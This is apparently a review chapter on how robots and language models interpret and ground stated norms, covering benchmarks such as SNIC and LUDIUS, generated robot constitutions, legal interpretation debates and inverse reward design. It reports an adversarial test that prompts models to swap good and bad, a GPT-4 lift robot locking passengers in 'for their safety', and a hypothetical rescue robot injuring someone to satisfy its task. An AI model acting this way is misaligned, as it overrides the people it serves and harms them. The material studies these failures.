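The robot picked the dirty mug when the task was cleaning and the clean one when it was cooking. Most people make the same choices. When Abrams and colleagues showed 54 people pictures of similar scenes, 81.4% picked a dirty mug for cleaning and 88.8% a clean one for cooking. 88.8% also expected a man in a café to grab another customer's mug if it was about to fall off the table, though hardly anyone expected it otherwise. The weakness of this approach is that people have to write the norms in a programming language. The robot had templates covering 20 combinations of norm and context, and it couldn't have learned a new one from a nurse.

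In *Where Norms and References Collide*, Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can do this without hand-written code. They wrote 120 short scenes and asked 210 people which object the speaker meant. They kept the 51 scenes in which the object they expected won or tied the vote, then varied the objects and rooms to produce 9,000 scenes, which they call SNIC (Situated Norms in Context).

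Given a plain description of the scene, twelve models, released mainly in 2024 and 2025, chose the expected object 44% of the time on average. Adding a description in formal logic did not change the average, but adding a list of the norms raised it to 71%. The best model, GPT-4.1, went from 57% with the plain description to 99.6% with the logic and the norms.

Abrams and colleagues conclude that the models have limited knowledge of the implicit norms, but their data on people make this less clear. In the 51 scenes, participants chose the expected object alone in only about half of their responses, and chose it together with others in another third. Most models scored between 39% and 69% on the same scenes. The comparison is rough because people could tick several objects, but the models may not have been much worse than people at guessing which norm the researchers intended. The list of norms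 removed the need to guess, and also specified which norm to put first when two conflicted.

The stronger finding is that a capable model can apply a norm almost perfectly once the norm is stated in words. SNIC makes this easier than it would be for a robot, because each scene already describes the objects as clean or dirty, while a robot would have to judge that from visual evidence such as coffee stains.

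### Written rule sets

In 2009, roboticists explained that they couldn't build Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics into a robot because the laws were in English. English is no longer an obstacle. In many current robots, a vision-language model takes in camera images, along with a request and the rules as text, and outputs commands such as "pick up the cup" for other software to carry out. The model does the parsing, classifying and grounding all at once, so nobody has to write a table of what "should" and "may" mean, but it is harder to find out which step failed when the robot does something wrong.

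If rules can be plain text, a robot can have hundreds of them. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, had a language model write them. They call such a rule set a constitution, and they produced it as follows:

1. They took ordinary pictures of homes and offices from robot and head-mounted cameras. Gemini 1.5 Pro suggested something that would make each scene dangerous, such as a small child or a chainsaw, and an image generator drew it in.
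2. For each new picture, Gemini wrote several contexts, good and bad instructions for each context, and rules against the bad ones. Grasping the chainsaw might be fine for a demolition robot but not for a butler clearing the table. One of the rules forbids pointing a running chainsaw at any living being.
3. To merge the rules, a program went through them and added each one only if the set didn't already cover it and it raised no ethical conflict.
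4. To amend a rule, a model imagined a situation where following it would be wrong, and then changed the rule to deal with that situation. The researchers repeated this up to ten times.

A model receives the rule set, the picture, the context and a proposed instruction, and decides whether the instruction breaks a rule. It also gives its reason, cites the rule and suggests a safer instruction.

Sermanet and colleagues compared the verdicts with people's judgements of which instructions were undesirable. They ran each test twice, once normally and once with an added prompt that told the model to swap its ideas of good and bad but still follow the rules strictly. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched people's judgements.

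| Rule set | Normal | Good and bad swapped | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6 | 33.6 | 58.6 |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1 | 65.1 | 75.1 |
| Asimov's three laws, amended ten times | 81.5 | 54.0 | 67.7 |
| 128 generated rules, merged | 85.6 | 63.4 | 74.5 |
| The same 128 rules, amended ten times | 87.7 | 80.9 | 84.3 |

The headline figure of 84.3% is the average of the two modes. In normal use, the best rule set improved agreement by only about 4 points over having no rules. Some of that gain may be luck, because this rule set was the best of 339 on these questions. It was about 298,000 characters long, the length of a short novel. A two-line rule set based on the idea of a good person did slightly better in normal use (88.8%), but fell to 61.3% when the model's values were swapped.

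The rule "do what a good person would do" depends on the model's idea of a good person, whereas "do not leave the fenced area" doesn't. Detailed rules are therefore most useful when you don't trust the model. Amendments improved the long rule set a lot but made Asimov's laws worse, so adding exceptions to a rule doesn't reliably improve it.

Sermanet and colleagues also tested a model with a set of rules on a video call showing a table. The model classed cutting a banana with a knife as acceptable and using the knife on a hand as unacceptable, citing its rule against harming living things. On another occasion it classed cutting the banana as unacceptable because it had a rule about fragile items and labelled the banana fragile.

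### Testing whether models can ground a rule

The successor to this test concentrates on such grounding problems. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) gave models a written limit, a picture and a request. A typical limit is that the robot can lift 10 kilograms with one arm and at most 20 with both. The user asks the model to point to the objects it can lift. If any point lands on an object that breaks the limit, the answer counts as a violation.

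The best model violated the limits in 38.6% of the 164 cases, and the worst did so in 75%. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 were much better at recognising danger in written scenarios, where they identified the most likely injury 92.3% of the time on average. The gap suggests that the models had more trouble connecting a rule to what they saw than understanding it, although the two tasks differ in more than the use of images. In one case, the rule was not to lift anything whose off-centre weight would make it rotate out of the gripper, and all three models chose an unsafe place to grasp the object.

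These are limits of the robot's body, not social norms, though a norm like "don't move anything fragile" requires the same kind of judgement. Jindal and colleagues found that the models did better with more time to reason before answering. A model trained to first reason through the written limits outperformed all the leading models of the time.

Google has since extended these tests to models that direct a robot through a whole task. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a model refuses unsafe commands, can tell whether a task is possible, and asks a person when it is unsure. Asking would be sensible if, for example, the model could not tell whether a box weighed 19 kilograms or 21. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that Google's latest reasoning model for robots follows safety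 instructions better than its predecessor and other leading models. It also reports that the model stopped a humanoid robot when a person came near and resumed work only once the area was clear.

### Following a family's stated rules

The LUDIUS benchmark of Kim and colleagues, from November 2026, tests whether models can both understand social rules and act on them. One of its six parts follows a Korean family through a simulated week around Seollal, the Lunar New Year. The model receives the household's rules in writing, such as serving elders before children. It sees the house through the robot's camera, hears what people say, and controls the robot with commands such as "move to", "pick up", "hand over" and "say". There are 100 scored episodes, most lasting two to four simulated minutes. To pass an episode about a household rule, the robot has to follow the rule and still do what the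 person needs, so it can't pass by refusing everything.

The table shows the percentage of episodes passed, the percentage in which a judge model found that the robot had aimed at an appropriate response, and the percentage of commands that worked.

| Model | Passed | Aimed right | Commands that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 87 | 91 | 91.7 |
| Grok 4.7 | 87 | 92 | 86.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 85 | 88 | 93.6 |
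| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82 | 85 | 90.7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 78 | 82 | 91.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 77 | 82 | 83.5 |
| Kimi K3 (open weights) | 72 | 79 | 72.8 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 37 | 56 | 56.5 |

With 100 episodes, a score in the eighties has a standard error of about 4 points, so the ranking of the top models is unreliable. The improvement since GPT-4o is much too large to be chance. Part of it comes from better basic control of the robot, since GPT-4o often wrote replies without using the "say" command, so nobody heard them.

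A robot can follow a rule and still fail its task. In one episode from Kim and colleagues, Emma has an exam in the afternoon and wants something filling to eat. A household rule forbids seaweed soup before an exam, and Grandma has said that everyone may now share the food from the ancestral ceremony, including the rice cakes. Of the eight runs the paper describes, four passed and four failed, but the robot steered Emma away from the soup in all of them. In two of the failed runs, it withheld the rice cakes because they were for the ceremony, although Grandma had already lifted that restriction. In a third, the robot, using GPT-6 Astra, said "Rice cakes it is" but didn't go to get them.

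A model could do well in this part of LUDIUS just by knowing Korean customs. To test this, Kim and colleagues reversed the rules in 11 episodes so that, for example, children got their food before elders. They ran seven models, which passed 57 of the 77 combinations of model and episode under the original rules, and 56 of those 57 under the reversed ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, used both hands to give an elder an object when the rule required it, and only one hand when the rule was reversed. In the one failure, Gemini used up its allowance of model calls by repeatedly searching its memory, which doesn't suggest that it was still following the old rule.

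This is strong evidence that the models followed the rule they had been given rather than repeating custom. It is less informative about the weaker models, because GPT-4o accounted for only one of the 57 combinations. Kim and colleagues also point out that all the rules concern one family's Seollal customs, and that changing them doesn't show that the models would cope with other households, communities or cultures. The family and its reactions are also simulated. Because Kim and colleagues designed every episode to have one appropriate outcome, the models seldom had to decide whether a rule applied in a case that the family might have argued about.

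## Why the words of a rule do not settle where it applies

Suppose an office kitchen robot is loading the dishwasher at two in the afternoon while a job interview goes on behind a thin wall. Casey tells it, "Don't run the dishwasher." The robot correctly identifies this as a prohibition and identifies which machine Casey means. At six, everyone has gone home and the dishwasher is full of dirty plates, but the robot still cannot determine from Casey's words whether it may start the machine.

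The argument that Casey's words can't settle this has three premises:

1. People state a rule in some particular situation.
2. They leave out what that situation makes obvious.
3. The words they do use fit several rules, which agree about that situation and disagree about others.

Casey may have meant "never run the dishwasher", "don't run it during interviews" or "don't run it while anyone next door needs quiet". All three rules forbid starting it at two, but only the first forbids starting it at six. If Robin takes a phone call next door tomorrow, the second rule allows running it during the call and the third doesn't. If the premises are true, the robot needs more than the words to choose among these rules, much as it needed more than detours to choose between the two bans on the wet corridor.

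### What speakers leave out

The first premise holds for spoken rules. It also holds for written rules, because whoever wrote them had some situations in mind, even though a robot can read them anywhere. A reader who doesn't know which situations those were has less to go on than someone who was present when the rule was given, so writing a rule down tends to make it harder to tell where it applies.

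Some evidence for the second premise comes from teaching. In *Flexibly Instructable Agents*, Huffman and Laird distinguish two kinds of instruction. An *implicitly situated* instruction, such as "Move to the yellow table", applies to the situation in which it is given. An *explicitly situated* instruction, such as "If the light is off, then turn it on", names at least part of the situation it applies to. In a record of one student learning to use a flight simulator, 119 of the 508 instructions (23%) were about a hypothetical situation, and the other 389 applied to the situation at the time.

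The three-quarters figure doesn't show how often people omit the conditions of a norm, because many instructions to a trainee pilot are steps to carry out at once and need no conditions. The difference between a one-time order and a lasting rule matters more here than the percentage, because the same sentence can express either. "Don't run the dishwasher," for example, could apply only this afternoon or from now on.

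Even when people say when an instruction applies, they usually describe only part of the situation. In one of Huffman and Laird's examples, a cook who is using chocolate chips is told to add them to the coconut mixture just before it goes into the pie pan. The cook has to infer that the instruction applies to this recipe at this step, and doesn't mean that chocolate chips must always go into coconut.

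Scheutz, in *Ethical Aspects and Challenges for Interactive Task Learning*, gives examples of instructions that leave out a norm. Someone who tells a robot to build a fence doesn't add that it mustn't take the neighbour's fence apart for materials. Someone who asks for a turkey dinner doesn't mention that the turkey should already be dead. People leave these things out because they assume the learner knows them, and Scheutz expects them to assume more when a robot seems humanlike. If so, people may give less complete rules to a robot that speaks fluently than to one that speaks clumsily.

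### Could a careful speaker list every condition?

Casey's words don't settle whether the ban holds at six o'clock, as the third premise says, even though the sentence contains no conditions. A robot could take the lack of conditions to mean that the ban always holds, but that answer would come from a policy of reading everything literally, and such a policy can go badly wrong. Scheutz imagines a search-and-rescue robot whose task is to find wounded people. It finds someone unhurt, concludes that it can't report a person who isn't wounded, and injures them so that it can.

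A better objection is that Casey could have been more careful. "Don't run the dishwasher while there's an interview next door" is only a few words longer and solves the problem at six o'clock. People who teach robots should probably talk like this more often. But adding conditions doesn't solve the problem in general, partly because each new condition also consists of words. For example, it is unclear whether the interview includes the ten minutes when the candidate is waiting alone.

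Engineers of self-driving cars face this problem with the rule "maintain a safe distance". According to *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), laws may offer an approximate threshold, such as two seconds, but people interpret it flexibly. One group of researchers set the rule's limits by analysing hundreds of lane changes to find how much sideways movement typically interferes with another car, since the wording didn't specify this. Few rules are worded more clearly than a speed limit, but another group let cars exceed speed limits by 5% to match how the police enforce them, so a car could drive at 105 km/h in a 100 km/h zone.

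Casey can also list only the conditions that come to mind. Twenty yes-or-no features of a kitchen give 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible situations. Casey needn't go through them all, because most features don't matter, but Casey does have to know which features to ignore. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that what a designer wants is too complex to write down exactly. Even with the 128 amended rules of Sermanet and colleagues, a model disagreed with people about roughly one instruction in eight.

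Extra conditions can even mislead. If Casey says "during interviews in the small room", the robot may conclude that the rule doesn't apply to interviews in the big room, when Casey was only being precise. That conclusion would be reasonable, given how listeners interpret what people choose to mention.

### What an omission tells the listener

In *Logic and Conversation*, the philosopher Grice (1975) argued that listeners assume speakers are cooperating with them. Two of his principles bear on omitted conditions. Under *quantity*, speakers should give as much information as the purpose requires and no more, and under *relation*, they should be relevant. Grice compared conversation to mending a car together, where a helper should pass exactly as many screws as the job needs at that moment.

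Suppose a driver says, "I am out of petrol," and a passer-by answers, "There is a garage round the corner." The driver can reason that the answer would be irrelevant unless the passer-by thought the garage might be open and have petrol to sell. The passer-by knows that the driver can work this out, and has done nothing to prevent it. So the passer-by has implied that the garage may be open, without saying it.

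The robot can reason about Casey in the same way. If Casey is being relevant, the remark should bear on something happening at two o'clock, and the noise next to an interview is a likely candidate. If Casey is also giving the right quantity of information, Casey would have named any condition that mattered and that the robot couldn't work out, such as a hose that leaks only on the hot cycle. Casey's silence is therefore evidence against hidden conditions that Casey knew about, but almost none against conditions obvious to both of them, which Casey would not have bothered to name.

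An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters for two of the rules, "never" and "not during interviews". Suppose that if Casey meant "never", there would be a 50% chance of hearing just "Don't run the dishwasher" and a 50% chance that Casey would add "ever". If Casey meant "not during interviews", and both Casey and the robot could hear the interview, the chance of the short sentence might be 80%. Hearing it would then multiply the odds of the interview rule over "never" by 1.6. Now suppose the interview is on another floor, and Casey knows the robot can't hear it. Casey would probably mention the interview, so the chance of the short sentence under the interview rule might be only 10%. Hearing the same sentence would then multiply the odds of "never" over the interview rule by 5.

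The robot therefore has to know what Casey thinks it can hear. If Casey overestimates its hearing, Casey won't mention the interview, and the robot will infer a permanent ban.

Grice stated these principles for exchanges of information, and noted that they need to be extended to cover attempts to direct what other people do. The principles also leave what a speaker implied indeterminate when several explanations would make the remark equally cooperative. "Not during interviews" and "not while anyone next door needs quiet" both make sense of Casey's interruption, so the principles don't help us choose between them.

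The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* lists this indeterminacy among the main problems for Grice's theory. It also shows how one sentence can carry different implications. "Some athletes smoke" often conveys that not all of them do. As an answer to "Do you know whether all athletes smoke?", it conveys that the speaker doesn't know. Casey's silence about weekends could likewise mean that weekends are no different, or that Casey has never thought about them. In the second case, Casey has no intention about weekends for the robot to infer, however well it reasons about conversation.

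### No vehicles in the park

Legal theorists have argued about the same problem since 1958, when the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. Hart held that a general word like "vehicle" must have a "core of settled meaning", where it clearly applies, and a "penumbra" of debatable cases around it. An ordinary car is in the core, while bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes are in the penumbra, where a judge has to consider what the rule ought to cover. A delivery robot on wheels would presumably be in the penumbra too.

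The American legal theorist Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, replied with the example of local patriots who want to mount a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck seems to be as much a vehicle as any car. But if the rule is meant to keep visitors safe, then, as *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park* (2020) explains the point, the memorial falls outside it because it poses no comparable risk.

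Fuller thought that we rely on a rule's purpose in easy cases too. We know at once that a noisy car must stay out because it would have to stay out whether the rule was meant to protect quiet or safety, so we don't notice that we considered the purpose.

Fuller's other example is a law against sleeping in railway stations. One man, waiting at 3 a.m. for a delayed train, is sitting upright and snoring gently. Another has brought a blanket and pillow and settled down for the night, but the police arrest him before he falls asleep. Only the first man has broken the law as worded. Fuller asks whether a judge who fined the second man and let the first go would be unfaithful to the law. Its wording seems too broad in the first case and too narrow in the second.

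Casey's rule can also forbid harmless actions and allow disruptive ones. It rules out running the dishwasher at six, even though that would disturb nobody, but the robot could switch on the coffee grinder at two without breaking the rule as worded.

Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, considers the station the better example of a conflict between a rule's words and its purpose. Somebody could argue that a truck fixed to a pedestal is no longer a vehicle, which would remove the conflict. The passenger in the station is physiologically asleep, so the conflict remains.

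Schauer also thinks Fuller drew the wrong conclusion about language. If the patriots had wanted to plant a bed of poppies, nobody would have thought of the vehicle rule. The truck is a puzzle only because it is a vehicle, so the word must have some meaning before anyone asks about the rule's purpose. People also understand new sentences from strangers, which they could hardly do if words got all their meaning from the occasion on which they are used.

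Tamanaha (2008), in *Revisting Hart v. Fuller*, saw what looked like a strong consensus for Hart, but a reviewer for the legal journal Jotwell switched from Hart's side to Fuller's while reading Schauer's article. For a robot, Schauer's poppies seem to show that words eliminate many possible rules, since nobody who says "Don't run the dishwasher" means "Don't water the plants". Fuller's sleeper seems to show that a case can fit a word perfectly and still not be one the rule is for. The third premise therefore holds in a modest form, which is that the words narrow down the candidate rules but usually leave more than one.

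The plain words of a rule sometimes give a silly result. Schauer treats whether to follow them anyway as a choice about how formal a legal system should be, and the choice can differ between systems. A robot that keeps to the words is at least predictable, which is an advantage if it is bad at guessing a rule's purpose.

### Language models as interpreters

Language models can disagree about whether a response complies with a rule, even though they can draw on countless examples of people interpreting each other. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) adapted 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, and asked five open models whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied with each one. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. For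 rules such as "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", at least one dissented in over 85%.

This is less chaotic than it sounds. If each of five models independently departs from the common answer 13% of the time, at least one will give a different answer in about half of cases ($1 - 0.87^5 \approx 0.50$). The rules were also much vaguer than "Don't run in the hospital", and the models were small by today's standards. Still, the same robot would have applied the rules differently depending on which of these models it used.

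He et al. told each of the five models to read the rules narrowly, then broadly, and looked at the cases where the two readings led to opposite verdicts. Without instructions on how to read the rules, all five models tended to give the same verdict as under their own broad reading, though not on every rule. In a separate example, GPT-4 played a robot operating a lift under Asimov's laws. A passenger had told it that the city was in lockdown because of a deadly virus. When a couple wanted to go to the lobby, it locked them in the lift to protect them from harm, and let them out only later, when it judged that keeping them there was riskier.

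Telling the models how to interpret a rule made them agree more often. On the five most disputed rules, He and colleagues tried twelve interpretive strategies based on legal practice. Giving the models no strategy produced the most disagreement, or close to it, on all five. But five models that have all been told to read a rule narrowly can agree on a scope that is too narrow.

A single model's answer can also hide that a question is open. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) raises this worry about judges who consult chatbots. One American judge used ChatGPT to test the meaning of "landscaping", the word at issue in an insurance dispute over an in-ground trampoline. *Speaking of Language* (2026) reports that leading models' answers to such questions match people's to some extent, but are sometimes implausible when the models have to choose yes or no. If the robot uses a model to decide whether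 it may run the dishwasher at six, the answer "Casey could have meant either" is more useful than "no".

### Treating an objective as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) formalises the problem and offers a way for a robot to keep track of what its instructions leave open. The instructions are reward functions instead of sentences. In the paper's example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. She expects dirt paths and lawns, and writes a reward function that works well on both. The robot then encounters lava, which Alice never considered. Her reward function doesn't penalise lava, so a robot that optimises the function as written drives into it.

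The proposed remedy is to treat the written reward function as evidence about what Alice wants, and to interpret it in the setting she had in mind. Let $\tilde w$ be the weights she wrote down, $w^*$ the weights that express what she really wants, and $\tilde M$ the environment she was thinking of. For a route $\xi$, let $\phi(\xi)$ count its features, such as the number of grass cells. The method assumes that

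$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \;\propto\; \exp\Big(\beta\; \mathbb{E}\big[\, w^{*\top}\phi(\xi) \;\big|\; \xi \sim \pi(\xi \mid \tilde w, \tilde M)\,\big]\Big).$$

In words, Alice is likely to write a reward function if a robot following it *in her environment* would do well by her true standards. The number $\beta$ expresses how good she is at this. Bayes' rule then turns the assumption round:

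$$P(w^* \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \;\propto\; P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M)\, P(w^*) .$$

A small invented map shows what the robot learns. The robot can reach the target over 8 cells of dirt or 6 cells of grass, and each dirt cell carries a penalty of 1 point. Alice can write that the penalty for each grass cell is either 3 points or 1, the same as dirt. In this example, $\beta = 1$ and the robot always chooses the route with the lowest total penalty.

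If Alice minds about grass, writing the higher cost sends the robot over the dirt, for a true score of −8, and writing the lower cost sends it over the grass, for −18, so she will almost certainly write the higher cost. If she doesn't mind, the scores are −8 and −6, so she will write the higher cost only 12% of the time. Seeing the higher cost therefore multiplies the odds that she minds by about 8.4.

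Alice can include a penalty for lava or leave it out, but her map has no lava, so the robot takes the same route either way. Both versions of her reward function score the same, and she is equally likely to write either, whatever she thinks about lava. The missing penalty therefore should not change the robot's beliefs about lava.

The result depends on the robot knowing which environment Alice had in mind. Suppose her map had included lava, with a shortcut through it. If she thought lava was disastrous, she would be unlikely to leave out a penalty for it, so the missing penalty would be strong evidence that lava is harmless. This is Grice's point about omissions again, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw the comparison themselves. When a person states a rule aloud, the robot usually has to guess which environment they had in mind.

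### From uncertainty to caution

The robot's uncertainty about lava is useful only if it affects what the robot does. Suppose the robot can now reach the target by a shortcut over 4 cells of dirt and 2 of lava, or by a detour over 10 cells of dirt. It assigns equal probability to a lava cell being worth −100, 0 or +100 points. These values average 0, so the expected score is −4 for the shortcut and −10 for the detour. A robot that maximises its expected score therefore drives into the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot plan for the worst case, in which the shortcut scores −204, so it takes the detour.

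They tested this in a simulation called Lavaland. Alice's map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. In the simpler versions, where the robot could recognise each type of terrain, it reliably avoided the lava. It also avoided the lava when one sensor's readings matched the target and another's matched grass, by heading for a target that matched on both sensors.

In a harder version, the robot had no lava detector and received only 50 numbers describing each cell. It still avoided lava when Alice's reward function used those numbers directly. It did worse when she first trained a classifier to label every cell as dirt, grass or target, then based her rewards on the labels. The robot then had to find weights on the 50 numbers that would reproduce behaviour based on those labels, and work out how uncertain to be about the weights. The experimenters, rather than real designers,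 chose the reward functions, some of them at random. The true objective must also be among those the robot considers. If the robot described terrain only by its colour values, probably none of its simple candidate objectives would fit what Alice wants.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of worst-case planning. The robot avoids lava because lava is new, so it would also avoid a giant pot of gold. In the example above, it treats a cell worth +100 the same as one worth −100. A real office is full of harmless new things, such as a carpet or a visitor's umbrella, and a robot that avoided them all would soon be of little use.

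What such a robot does instead depends on the baseline it uses to judge the worst case. If it compares every option with staying where it is, it tends to stay put when it is very uncertain. If it compares them with what it would have met on Alice's map, it looks for a route like the ones she expected. The second baseline did better in Lavaland, where such a route usually existed. Neither baseline helps much when the robot has a duty to carry out. For example, a robot bringing medicine to a patient shouldn't stop because the only corridor has a new floor.

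Alice could also supply more evidence. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate reward function for each of several environments, and the robot treats each as a separate observation of the same true objective:

$$P(w^* \mid \tilde w_1, \dots, \tilde w_N) \;\propto\; P(w^*) \prod_{i=1}^{N} P(\tilde w_i \mid w^*, \tilde M_i) .$$

If one of the maps has lava across the best route, Alice will notice and penalise lava there, without having to find one function that suits every map. She can do this only if someone has thought to put lava on a map. The formula also assumes that she writes each function independently, so if she copies the first one ten times, the robot will count one opinion as ten.

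Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected questions to be the key to the problem, because the robot can ask about things its user didn't think of. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a procedure in which the robot asks the user about the states it is most uncertain about. The method allows for answers that reveal preferences the user couldn't easily have written down. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) notes that the objectives a person might really have may differ from those the person can choose to write.

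But Scheutz warns that a robot that keeps asking people to rephrase instructions will quickly frustrate them. Uncertainty alone isn't a good enough reason to ask, since the robot will be uncertain about nearly everything in a new building. Whether it asks should also depend on what it would do with the answer. The robot can just go round the lava if that adds one step, but it should ask Alice if the detour would add an hour.

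## Using examples to correct the scope of a stated rule

Casey's words may fit several rules, but a robot often knows of cases that eliminate some of them. If Casey shouts "Don't touch my stuff!" after letting the robot wash Casey's plates all week, the ban presumably has an exception for dirty plates. Tan and colleagues, who came up with the example of Casey's mug, built a system that uses such cases to narrow a stated rule before storing it.

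### Rules that hold with a probability

The robot stores its general rules as logical clauses, such as

$$\text{forbid}(\text{trash}, O) \leftarrow \text{ownedBy}(O, A),\ \text{isAgent}(A),$$

which means that it may not throw away an object $O$ if some agent $A$ owns it. Conditions can also refer to an object's colour or the area it is in. Separately, the robot keeps a list of verdicts on single objects. A verdict can illustrate a rule or be an exception to one, as when the robot may handle everything of Blake's except a favourite pencil.

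For each object and each person, the robot also stores the probability that the person owns the object. The probabilities for one object can add up to more than 1, because people can own things jointly. Since the robot is unsure who owns what, its rules hold only with some probability. If it is 75% sure that a wallet belongs to Alexis, the only person it knows, the rule above gives a probability of 0.75 that throwing the wallet away is forbidden. The robot obeys the rule if that probability is above a threshold the user sets.

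### Four ways to revise the rules

The robot has a separate procedure for each kind of lesson:

1. *Someone forbids an action on one object.* The robot starts with a rule that has no conditions, and so forbids the action on everything. It then adds conditions, looking for a rule that still covers this object but covers as few objects as possible that it knows are allowed.
2. *Someone allows an action on one object.* The robot finds every rule that forbids it. Within each rule, it looks for a part that contains this object and as few known forbidden objects as possible, and cuts that part out.
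3. *Someone states a prohibition.* The robot adds conditions to the rule so that it covers as few known allowed objects as possible, then stores it.
4. *Someone states a permission.* The robot adds conditions so that the permission covers as few known forbidden objects as possible, then cuts the result out of its existing prohibitions.

The robot makes a change only if the remaining errors are below a set limit, and it deletes any rule that another rule makes redundant.

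In the procedures for stated rules, the robot adds conditions but never removes any. Tan and colleagues justify this with Grice's principles. Someone who says "Don't touch my stuff!" may leave out the condition "while I'm using it" because it is obvious. But someone who meant "Don't touch anybody's stuff!" would hardly have said "my".

The robot can still learn the wider ban, but it needs examples. In one video, people forbade Baxter to pick up three owned blocks and allowed it to pick up an unowned one. It inferred that it shouldn't pick up anything that belonged to someone and refused to pick up the next owned block.

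### From a rule to an exception

A small invented case shows how the robot revises a rule. Casey says, "Don't touch my stuff!", and the robot stores "forbid picking up if Casey owns it". It has these verdicts on Casey's belongings, the last of which arrives after the rule:

| Object | Colour | Place | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | blue | desk | forbidden |
| Notebook | red | desk | forbidden |
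| Plate | blue | sink | allowed |

The rule forbids picking up the plate, so the robot has to add an exception that covers it. An exception for "Casey's blue things" would cover the plate, but also the forbidden mug. An exception for "Casey's things in the sink" covers the plate and nothing forbidden, so the robot adds that one. The revised rule is "forbid picking up if Casey owns it and it is not in the sink".

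If the mug had been white, both ways of narrowing the rule would have fitted the verdicts equally well, and the robot might have concluded that it could take anything blue from Casey's desk. Even the better rule only approximates what Casey meant, because it lets the robot take a pan out of the sink while Casey is scrubbing it. To learn "while I'm using it", the robot would need a condition for whether an object is in use.

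A ban can also show that the robot is wrong about an object's owner. Suppose someone stops it from throwing away a wallet that it thinks probably belongs to nobody. If more than 10% of the verdicts it has received conflict with its rules, it looks for a new rule. Otherwise it keeps the rules and updates its belief about the owner:

$$P(\text{owned} \mid \text{forbidden}) = \frac{P(\text{forbidden} \mid \text{owned})\,P(\text{owned})}{P(\text{forbidden})} .$$

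Suppose a robot thinks there is a 30% chance that Alexis owns a wallet, and its only rule against throwing things away concerns owned objects. If a person stops it from throwing the wallet away, Bayes' rule puts the probability that Alexis owns the wallet at 1 × 0.3 / 0.3 = 1. The robot becomes certain that the wallet is Alexis's, even if the person stopped it only because the bin was full.

### What the simulated tests measured

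Tan and colleagues tested the system in a simulation with 20 coloured blocks and three agents. Each agent owned five blocks, and the other five had no owner. The robot had to discover three rules: don't throw away anything owned, don't pick up the second agent's blocks, and don't collect red blocks. The table gives the accuracy of the rules the robot inferred from verdicts on all, half or a quarter of the blocks, averaged over 100 trials.

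| | All | Half | A quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners known for certain | 0.995 | 0.945 | 0.787 |
| Owners known with 40–80% certainty | 0.889 | 0.842 | 0.761 |
| No learning, everything allowed | 0.583 | 0.583 | 0.583 |

The score of 0.995 is weak evidence of how the robot would handle new cases, because it had already received the verdict on every block. The result for a quarter of the blocks is more relevant, but it is less impressive than a comparison with 0.583 suggests, because a robot that refused to throw anything away and allowed everything else would have scored 0.75. That robot would have missed every ban on picking up and collecting, though, some of which the learned rules caught.

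The robot can also get the verdicts right with the wrong rule. When it had few verdicts to learn from or was unsure about owners, its rules often differed considerably in meaning from the true ones. In the simulation, blocks with the same owner lay close together, so a rule about an area could give nearly the same verdicts as a rule about an owner, but the area rule would fail as soon as somebody moved a block.

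In a second test, the robot had to collect all the blocks or throw them all away, except where a rule forbade it. It started with no rules and was corrected each time it did something forbidden or held back unnecessarily. It made 6.3 mistakes on each task. A robot that assumed everything was allowed would have made 8.75 mistakes when collecting and 15 when throwing away. The improvement is large for throwing away, but a robot that refused to throw away any block would have made only 5 mistakes, one for each unowned block.

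Nobody stated a rule in either test. In a separate test, the experimenters gave the robot the rules but measured how well it guessed who owned what. Its accuracy was about the same as when it learned the rules itself (0.896 and 0.897). Tan and colleagues expect that stating rules would improve performance, which is plausible, but their tests don't show how much it helps or how often the robot narrows a stated rule correctly.

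### The preference for narrower rules

A robot that has received only rebukes also has to choose between narrower and wider bans. Suppose Casey owns 20 things, 4 of which are mugs, and all three rebukes so far were about Casey's mugs. The ban could cover Casey's mugs or all of Casey's belongings. If each rebuke is an independent random draw from the forbidden objects, then a rule $h$ that forbids $\text{size}(h)$ objects gives $n$ particular rebukes the probability

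$$P(D \mid h) = \left(\frac{1}{\text{size}(h)}\right)^{n} .$$

The probability of these three rebukes is $(1/4)^3 = 1/64$ under the mug rule and $(1/20)^3 = 1/8{,}000$ under the belongings rule, so they are 125 times as likely under the mug rule. Psychologists call this the size principle. If the ban covered everything Casey owns, it would be a suspicious coincidence that all three rebukes were about mugs. The robot should also consider how likely each rule was before the rebukes. If bans on all of a person's belongings are ten times as common as bans on their mugs, the odds in favour of the mug rule fall to 12.5 to 1.

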